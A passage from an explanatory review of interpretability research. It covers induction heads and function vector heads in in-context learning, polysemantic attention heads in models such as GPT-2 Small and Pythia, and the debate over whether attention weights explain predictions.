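Yin and Steinhardt got the opposite result on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the token-loss difference. They repeated the ablations with exclusion and calculated this difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as the models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either type of head did not do much more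 harm than removing random heads.

The two studies therefore disagree mostly about what to call in-context learning. Induction heads matter more if the term means predicting later tokens in ordinary text better than earlier ones, and function vector heads matter more if it means learning a task from examples. The results for the smallest models are harder to reconcile, since Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning in small models. However, their small models had no MLP layers, and they did not exclude function vector heads.

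A likely reason for the reversal is that ordinary text is full of repetition. When a name or phrase has already occurred, a model can predict it by copying, and there is more to copy at the 500th token than at the 50th. But few-shot tasks such as naming a word's opposite or a country's capital usually need an answer that does not appear in the prompt.

### From induction to function vectors during training

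Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and quickly reached full strength. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, so function vector heads can't explain the early improvement.

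Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They offer two conjectures:

- Induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. A head first learns the simpler mechanism, then replaces it with one that is more effective. This fits the order in which the heads appear, but it does not account for function vector heads that never had a high induction score.
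- Function vector heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores fall because they begin to do other things as well. Yin and Steinhardt object that function vector heads without high induction scores also matter a great deal for few-shot learning.

Their objection to the second conjecture depends on their cutoff for induction scores. Their ablations treat a head just outside the top 2% as having no significant induction score, but it could still do a lot of induction. Eight checkpoints are also too few to show exactly when a head changes. To test the first conjecture, they suggest removing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

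For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. Correctly predicting that "leys" would follow "Durs" a second time, for example, did not lower the loss. They named the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

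The researchers tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model must produce the answer instead of finding it in the prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so one of the examples in the prompt can happen to have the right one. They therefore also ran a version in which no example had the right answer.

| | Ordinary training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
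| Heads with an induction score that ever exceeded 0.8, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Hapax greatly weakened copying but hardly changed average accuracy on the abstractive tasks. When no example had the right answer, 28 tasks showed a statistically significant difference between the two models, and the Hapax model did better on 26 of them. The ordinary model's accuracy fell, probably because it could no longer copy answers from the examples. On tasks where the answer is in the prompt, the Hapax model did worse in all but one of the cases with a significant difference.

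In a control run, Şahin and colleagues ignored the loss on the same number of tokens but chose them at random. The model could still repeat random tokens with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000, so the effect depends on which tokens are left out and not only on how many.

Function vector heads still formed under Hapax and mattered for abstractive tasks. This counts against a strong version of the first conjecture, in which function vector heads can develop only after a burst of strong induction heads. A weaker version could still be true, because Hapax did not remove induction completely. One head still scored above 0.8, and by the end of training the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was about a third of the ordinary model's. Both models had low accuracy on the abstractive tasks, so harder tasks might depend on induction in ways that these tasks would not reveal. The main comparison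 used one training run for each method, but two other pairs of runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had found. Under Hapax it got worse, even though few-shot learning developed at about the same time in both models. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only for texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The jump that first linked induction heads to in-context learning was therefore mostly an improvement in copying, which induction heads do by definition.

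### Where ablating induction heads does hurt

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that induction heads matter for tasks with examples. They ablated a small share of the highest-scoring induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, report that this cut the benefit of the examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks and also reduced it on ordinary language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt say that Crosbie and Shutova did not separate induction heads from function vector heads.

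Sabry and Belz also ran an ablation, in a study that tried to strengthen induction heads. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for each version of a given size. One version was trained only on natural text. Another was also trained, mostly in the early stages, on short snippets in which 20 random tokens occurred twice. Two further versions used snippets with the second half reversed, or a mixture. The snippets caused induction heads to form in earlier layers of the two smaller models but did not consistently improve few-shot accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on 19 simple tasks from the collection by Todd and colleagues.

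The researchers then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Since no layer has more than 24 heads, this presumably means one head per layer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the 19 tasks, compared with removing the same number of random heads.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying snippets: induction heads removed | With copying snippets: random heads removed |
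|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in every case. The effect was largest in the models trained without snippets, which suggests that extra training on copying produced more induction heads without making the model more dependent on them. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can become easier to detect without becoming more important to the model's performance. The figures are noisy, though. Removing random heads from the smallest model raised accuracy by 17%, which they attribute to noise or a regularising effect.

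These results are compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt, who also saw damage from removing induction heads until they excluded function vector heads from the ablation. Sabry and Belz describe no such exclusion. Their models also have at most 1 billion parameters, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random heads in models above that size. Some of the 19 tasks, such as choosing an item from a list, can be solved by copying from the prompt. Settling the matter would require repeating the ablation without removing function vector heads and reporting the copying tasks separately.

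Induction heads are clearly important when the answer is always in the prompt. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models sequences built from a few fixed blocks of random tokens. The blocks contain the same tokens in different orders, so "c" might be followed by "a" in one block and by "b" in another. A head that attends equally to everything that has followed "c" will not predict the next token well. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

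This experiment supports the matching-and-copying label and makes it more precise. Over the course of a sequence, some induction heads in later layers learn to attend to what followed the current token in the right kind of block. One such head, 19.3 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, also does this in English. In a text that mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, then the Alamo again followed by "San", the head attends from that last "San" more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". Head 2.3, an induction head in an earlier layer, attends to both about equally.

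The first head in the two-head circuit may also need a broader label. Head 13.4 always attends to the preceding token, so it looks like an ordinary previous token head. When Saanum and colleagues ablated it, induction head 14.3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but almost lost the ability to choose the right one. Head 13.4 must therefore pass on more than the identity of the preceding token, at least in these sequences.

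### Task recognition and task learning

Later work has also begun to split the function vector label. Examples in a prompt can teach a model what kinds of answer are possible and which answer goes with which input. If the examples are film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", a model that has learned only the first will always choose one of these two words but may choose the wrong one. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads responsible for these two abilities.

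Each attention head gets two scores, calculated from the unembedding vectors of the possible answers. The task recognition score measures how much of a head's output lies along these vectors, whichever answer it favours. The task learning score measures how strongly that part of the output favours the correct answer over the others. The researchers ablated the top 3% of heads on each score in Llama 3 8B, using seven classification datasets and eight examples per prompt.

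Ablating the task recognition heads cut the share of responses that were among the possible answers from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Ablating the task learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but that share by only about 10%. Two changes to the prompts gave results that fit this division. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving nothing to learn about which answer goes with which text, ablating the task learning heads made almost no further difference. When they replaced the answers with arbitrary tokens, ablating the task recognition heads mattered much less.

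Ablating induction heads had nearly the same effect as ablating task recognition heads, so the model lost accuracy mainly because it stopped choosing from the possible answers. This could explain why induction heads seem important in some few-shot experiments. In classification, the prompt contains the possible answers, and a head that copies any of them helps the model give a possible answer, even if it favours the wrong one. But Yang and colleagues did not leave out task recognition heads when they ablated induction heads, so their experiment has the same problem that Yin and Steinhardt tried to solve with exclusion. The similarity also comes partly from the score, since any head that copies answers from the examples writes along those answers' unembedding vectors.

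Yang and colleagues also inserted the heads' outputs into prompts without examples, as Todd and colleagues had done. In classification, outputs from task recognition heads raised accuracy to about the few-shot level, while outputs from task learning heads helped less. The task learning heads worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers. A vector that makes a model perform a task may therefore do so by indicating which answers are possible or how to choose among them, and the function vector score doesn't distinguish the two.

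That is a reason to doubt that "function vector head" names a single job, but it doesn't show how to divide the heads that already have the label. Yang and colleagues chose their heads with new scores and did not sort the ones Todd and colleagues had found. They also say Yin and Steinhardt found a strong overlap between induction heads and function vector heads, but in most of the 12 models the two sets had no heads in common. A different division, into writers and cancellers, does start from the original label, but nobody has shown how the two divisions fit together.

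## Heads that do several jobs

### Two jobs in one prompt

Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does several unrelated things in different contexts. A label can be accurate for every sentence in an experiment and still misdescribe the head, because those sentences may involve only one of its jobs. For example, researchers can't learn from the indirect object sentences what a name mover does in a web address or a line of code.

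Head 1.4 of a small transformer, with four layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, does two things within a single prompt. In 2023, researchers studied how this model completes Python docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside a function. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last". Its docstring has a line for each one, starting with "param", so after the lines for "load" and "size" the next "param" calls for "files". Activation patching pointed to these steps:

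1. In the list of arguments, at the comma after "size", head 1.4 attends back to "size". Another head passes this on to "files", which now carries the information that "size" came before it.
2. At the last "param" in the docstring, head 1.4 attends to "size", the word that followed the previous "param".
3. Two heads in the last layer use this match to find "files" and copy it.

In the first step, head 1.4 acts as a previous token head, although it also attends to other nearby tokens. In the second, it acts as an induction head.

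To see what decides whether head 1.4 acts as an induction head or a previous token head, the researchers put the same token before and after three random words. From the second copy, an induction head would attend to the first of the three words, and a previous token head to the last. When the repeated token was "param", the head followed the induction pattern. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most other words, such as "lemon", it attended to the start-of-text token, which the researchers took to mean that it was inactive. The current token isn't the only influence, since the head seemed to switch back to induction when an equals sign came just before the second comma.

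### The docstring head on ordinary text

A follow-up study the same year examined head 1.4 on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mixture of web text and code. This gave about 5 million attention patterns, one for each token the head attended from. The researchers wrote rules for a few simple behaviours and assigned a pattern to a behaviour if it accounted for at least 95% of the pattern's attention. Attending to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity. Many patterns fitted no rule, including about 87% of those at line breaks followed by three or seven spaces. In most of that 87%, the head seemed to attend to another line break with a larger indentation, a job the docstring study had not found.

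The researchers tested whether these behaviours affect the model's output by writing prompts for three of them and forcing the head to attend only to the start-of-text token at the position where each behaviour occurs.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first: normal | Right token ranked first: attention blocked | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
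| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Blocking the head at other positions made little difference. All three behaviours can therefore affect the model's predictions, but the researchers designed the prompts to bring them out, so we can't tell from the table how often each one matters in ordinary code. The researchers suspect that training gives one head many purposes because this saves parameters, but they made little progress in explaining how the head carries them out.

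### A successor head that also helps with acronyms

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) labelled a head in a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, as a successor head based on its weights, then found that it was polysemantic. A successor head turns a token into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They looked for these heads with the same kind of OV test that McDougall and colleagues ran on head 10.7, using tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes for "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

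The strongest one in Pythia 1.4B, head 12.0, appears to rely on ten directions in its input, one for each final digit, so that "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a direction. When the researchers took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Edits like this, from a smaller digit to a larger one, worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Edits to a smaller digit worked much less well.

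This is strong support for the label, but the weight test covers only tokens that have a successor, and it compares "Tuesday" only with other days. It would miss anything the head does with other words. Gould and colleagues therefore ran the model on 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile and mean-ablated the head's direct effect. They sorted the tokens where this raised the loss into four behaviours:

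| Behaviour | Simplified rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five tokens to which the head attends most | "14- and" → "15" |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter begins the word to which the head attends most | "Microsoft Test Manager (" → "MT" |
| Copying | The next token is a repeat of one of the five | – |
| Greater-than | The next token comes later in the same sequence as one of the five but is not a successor | "first" → "third" |

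Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, and 28.7% fitted none of the four behaviours. The greater-than cases may be a by-product of succession, since the head's OV weights generally favour later members of a sequence over earlier ones. Acronyms have no obvious connection with counting, so they are stronger evidence that the head is polysemantic. "Successor head" still correctly names its largest known job.

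### Splitting a layer's output into features

Kissane and colleagues looked for extra jobs in all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, using the sparse autoencoders that also helped them study the role of "and" in the naming circuit. Before the output matrix W_O, each head has a 64-number vector, the attention-weighted sum of the values it reads. Joining the vectors of a layer's 12 heads gives one vector z with 768 numbers, which the autoencoder approximates as

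z ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(z) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(z) is the strength of feature i. In most layers, 20 or fewer features are active on average. A researcher interprets a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest and checking which tokens' logits it raises.

The autoencoder works on the whole layer, but each direction dᵢ consists of 12 slices, one for each head. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

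hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

If the slices for three heads have lengths of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 0.9/1.5, or 60%.

For each head, the researchers read the ten features with the highest shares. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, and they concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. That figure depends on human judgement about what counts as related, and on only ten features per head. The autoencoders also lose some information. Replacing a layer's real output with the approximation preserved between 76% and 99% of the amount by which the layer lowers the model's loss, depending on the layer.

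Kissane and colleagues checked one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and that it helps complete web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote prompts for both tasks and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. Wang and colleagues had identified this head only as a backup name mover.

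### Long-prefix and short-prefix induction

GPT-2 Small's two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, appear to do different kinds of induction, though the usual label makes them look redundant. The features of head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, as when "A B C" appears and then "A B" again. Kissane and colleagues call this long-prefix induction. Head 5.5 mostly does short-prefix induction, which needs only one matching token.

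Two tests that did not use the autoencoder confirmed the difference. The first varied the number of matching tokens in random sequences. Head 5.1's induction score rose from below 0.3 for one matching token to above 0.7 for longer matches, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one. The second test used real examples of long-prefix induction from the training data and replaced the second "A" with a random token, so that only "B" still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 kept an average of 0.43.

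The second test is better evidence than the features alone because it changes exactly the condition that separates the two proposed labels. The standard induction score could hardly have revealed the difference, because at least two tokens always match from the second token of the repeat onwards. The division may not hold in every model, since earlier work on a two-layer model found long-prefix behaviour in both of its induction heads.

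### Splitting the weights

The autoencoders describe what heads write but not what determines where they attend. *Beyond Components* also splits the QK weights, using singular value decomposition. It trains a weight between 0 and 1 for each resulting direction, aiming to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. On the naming task, a reduced model with about 9% of the directions matched the full model 77% of the time.

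Three directions stood out in name mover 9.6. One gives names an average score of +3.52 and action words such as "went" −4.44. Another responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention ("Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second). The third responds almost only to the first token of the text.

The paper presents these as independent computations within one head. But a name mover has to tell names from other words to attend to them, so the first two directions could be parts of the job it already had. The training also keeps only directions that help with the chosen task, so it would tend to discard any that serve a different job. The researchers acknowledge that they assume the directions correspond to meaningful operations and have not established what each one causes.

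Singular value decomposition also requires the directions to be at right angles, and *Beyond Components* applies it to one head at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, drop both restrictions. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into many simple parts that add up to approximately the original. They train the parts so that the model needs only a few on any input and its output barely changes when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In the attention layers, the parts usually span several heads. If this holds in larger models, a head is the wrong unit because it can do several jobs and can share a job with other heads.

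Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, object that a weight matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which parts the model uses. Their method ties each part to a feature in the model's activations. In GPT-2 Small, it found a part of head 3.0 that detects duplicate names and a part of head 5.5 that performs induction, both of which feed an inhibition part of head 8.6. These roles match the published labels, which the method had no access to during training. The match is some support for the labels, though the researchers knew them when they interpreted the parts.

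### Several jobs or one broader job

Whether a head does several jobs also depends on how broadly the jobs are described. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that narrower studies had already labeled. One, a "line width" head, attends from one line break to the previous one and helps compute the line's length. On broader text, it also joins the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

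The researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each plot, which supports splitting the label. The obvious description of the year behaviour was still slightly too broad. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 the same way, but the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

One head was labeled "answer selection" for its role in multiple-choice questions. None of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, yet its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. In every example the researchers examined, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. They suggest that the head has one general job, which is to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text. They are not fully convinced, because they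 examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

A common explanation for polysemantic components is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats this as only one possible explanation, for heads as well as neurons, and Luger and colleagues make the point for heads in particular. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings, but a head can write the results of different jobs in different directions, so later layers can distinguish them without other heads.

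### Features need labels too

After a head is split into features or directions, someone still has to name the pieces, usually by reading the passages where they are most active. These names can fail on other passages, just as a head's label can. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features for induction, each tied to one predicted token, such as "board". Luger and colleagues object that methods of this kind break succession and induction into many features when each might be better understood as a single behaviour. Their objection also casts some doubt on the 90% figure, since a head that does one broad job could have ten features that look unrelated.

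One argument for narrow labels is that they are easier to test. For example, the "board" feature in a two-layer model should be active when the current token was followed by "board" earlier in the text. Kissane and colleagues wrote a rule to detect this pattern and found that it was almost always present when the feature was strongly active. In a million tokens, they also found 68 cases where the pattern was present but the feature was inactive, and after reading them judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction there. Few labels for whole heads have been tested both for activity without the labeled pattern and for the pattern without activity.

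A feature's label can also be used just as a hypothesis. The evidence that heads 5.1 and 5.5 differ comes from changing the text and measuring attention, so it would hold even if the autoencoder's features were meaningless.

Cao and colleagues test the parts by showing a language model four passages where a part is active and one from a different part, and asking it to pick out the intruder. For one MLP matrix in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with Cao and colleagues' parts and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with parts from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues had found their parts highly interpretable in their own, much smaller model, so the method may not scale well. Passing this test shows only that the passages have something in common. The part's output may still mean something else, so Cao and colleagues also compare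 each part with the feature it affects most in a separately trained autoencoder.

Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test for whole heads. The test is to replace a polysemantic head with several new heads that each do one of its jobs, then check that the new heads together reproduce the original's output. They have not yet tried this on the line width head, although its three behaviours are unusually easy to tell apart.

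## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Many functional labels began with a map of where a head attends. In 2019, researchers disagreed about the bolder claim that attention weights explain individual predictions. It was common to highlight the words with the largest weights and present them as the reasons for the model's output.

Most of the evidence came from text classifiers built on recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state. The usual network in these studies, a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads the text in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can hold information about every other word. A single attention layer then weights the hidden states, and a classifier makes its prediction from their weighted sum

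c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

where hₜ is the hidden state at word t and αₜ is its attention weight.

### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, words with larger weights should also matter more by other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on tasks that included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, recognising diagnoses in hospital records, answering questions about a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

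The first test compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Kendall's τ measures how closely two of the resulting rankings agree. It is the share of word pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

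On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on just over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. The average τ between attention weights and leave-one-out scores was about 0.30. Across all datasets, the average τ with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the low values came from the LSTM, because its hidden states mix information from different words. When they replaced it with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews. Low values could also arise because a long text has many unimportant words whose ranking is arbitrary. But this should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out on every dataset except one.

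For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the model gave "waste" a large weight and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed this output by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. The weights they found were often almost as different from the originals as possible.

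The clearest exception was diabetes diagnosis. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record reveal the diagnosis.

### Erasing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They trained classifiers with five or ten classes on product, restaurant and film reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers. They erased a vector by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1.

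Some of the models tested attend to whole sentences in the last step, usually ten or fewer per document. Erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight almost always changed the model's output probabilities more than erasing a random sentence did. But in about 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's decision.

The top sentence may still have been relevant. A question about sport may have several sentences that mention sport, each enough on its own to classify it.

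Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance well, this should take few erasures. It usually took fewer than erasing in a random order, but ranking the items by gradient often worked better. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

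The encoder again made a large difference. In models that attend to single words and have recurrent encoders, the decision often stayed the same until most of the words were removed. It changed much sooner in those whose encoders mix only neighbouring words, and sooner still in those without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention weights ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder claim than the one in the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

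### Why different weights can give the same output

If the vectors in a weighted sum are nearly identical, redistributing the weights barely changes the sum. Suppose a classifier represents each of three words as a two-number vector and uses attention weights to sum the vectors. It then subtracts twice the sum's second number from the first and applies the logistic function to get the probability that a review is positive. The table compares two attention patterns on two invented sets of vectors.

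| | Similar vectors | Different vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "waste" | (1.00, 2.00) | (1, 2) |
| Vector for "was" | (1.02, 1.98) | (2, 1) |
| Vector for "movie" | (0.98, 2.01) | (1, 1) |
| Weighted sum with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (1.000, 1.999) | (1.1, 1.8) |
| Weighted sum with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | (1.014, 1.985) | (1.8, 1.1) |
| Probability of a positive review, first weights | 4.8% | 7.6% |
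| Probability of a positive review, second weights | 4.9% | 40.1% |

With the similar vectors, moving most of the attention from "waste" to "was" changes almost nothing. To see why, write each vector as a shared part m plus a difference dₜ. Because both sets of weights sum to 1, m contributes equally to both outputs, and the change in output is

Σₜ (βₜ − αₜ) dₜ

where α and β are the two sets of weights. If the differences dₜ are small, the change is small too, unless the classifier is very sensitive to them.

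Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that LSTM hidden states do resemble each other. They measured conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of the hidden states in the text, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. For IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. The LSTMs also gave a lot of weight to punctuation, which made up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but got 28.6% of the attention.

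At a conicity of 0.69, the vectors still differ considerably, so their similarity is probably only part of why the weights are interchangeable. But when Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states apart, shuffling the weights did affect the predictions. The training lowered conicity on IMDB to 0.08 and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. In a trained model, parameters trained together with the rest of the network produce the attention weights. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights for each text separately, without requiring the model's parameters to produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the output is a single probability, so many sets of 179 weights give the same result. Finding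 such a set for each text doesn't show that any one model would produce those weights across a whole dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a second explanation of a prediction does not make the first one false, so attention weights may explain a prediction even if other explanations exist.

They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers:

- Uniform weights: train the model with equal weights on every word. If it does as well as before, it had little need for attention, and its weights are a poor test case. They dropped two news datasets for this reason.
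- Random seeds: train the same model eight times from different starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. They were fairly stable on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but varied widely for patients without diabetes, where Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are therefore less surprising.
- Guided model: give the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word without context, and see whether they help it.
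- Trained adversary: train a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. Of the several adversaries they trained, the table includes the one whose weights they used to guide the simpler model.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
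|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned normally | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, trained as an adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simpler model, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler model, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler model, from the normal LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simpler model, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

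The adversarial model classified about as well as the normal LSTM on three of the four datasets, and a milder adversary matched the LSTM on diabetes. These results clearly show that adversaries exist, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. However, a complete model could not shift its attention as far as their separate searches had suggested without affecting its predictions.

The simpler model did best with the normal LSTM's weights on three datasets. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on every dataset except anaemia. The normal weights therefore pick out words useful for the task. But those words may not be the ones that determine the LSTM's own prediction, because the simpler model is a different network.

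Later results suggest that alternative weights are harder to find in some settings. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the adversarial training to produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added a training objective that made a classifier's attention harder to change without affecting its predictions.

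### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often confused the two. An attention map that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible even if the model didn't rely on that word.

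Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in it.

They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, and that even a useful explanation may be unfaithful. For example, a system might highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

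Tests of faithfulness depend on assumptions. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace's search assumes that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary depends more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Both assumptions are doubtful because a network can reach the same answer in different ways. Erasure tests often assume that each part of the input contributes independently, but this assumption fails when two sentences carry the same information.

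Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods with single counterexamples, since any simplified explanation will be wrong somewhere. They call for measuring how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

A functional label is meant to describe the model's actual computation, so it has to be faithful. A name mover's attention map makes its label plausible, but path patching and the test of the OV weights gave evidence that the label is faithful.

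### From one attention layer to many

The 2019 numbers don't apply directly to transformers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the earlier work mostly concerned encoder models used for classification, and Serrano and Smith warned that other forms of attention might behave differently.

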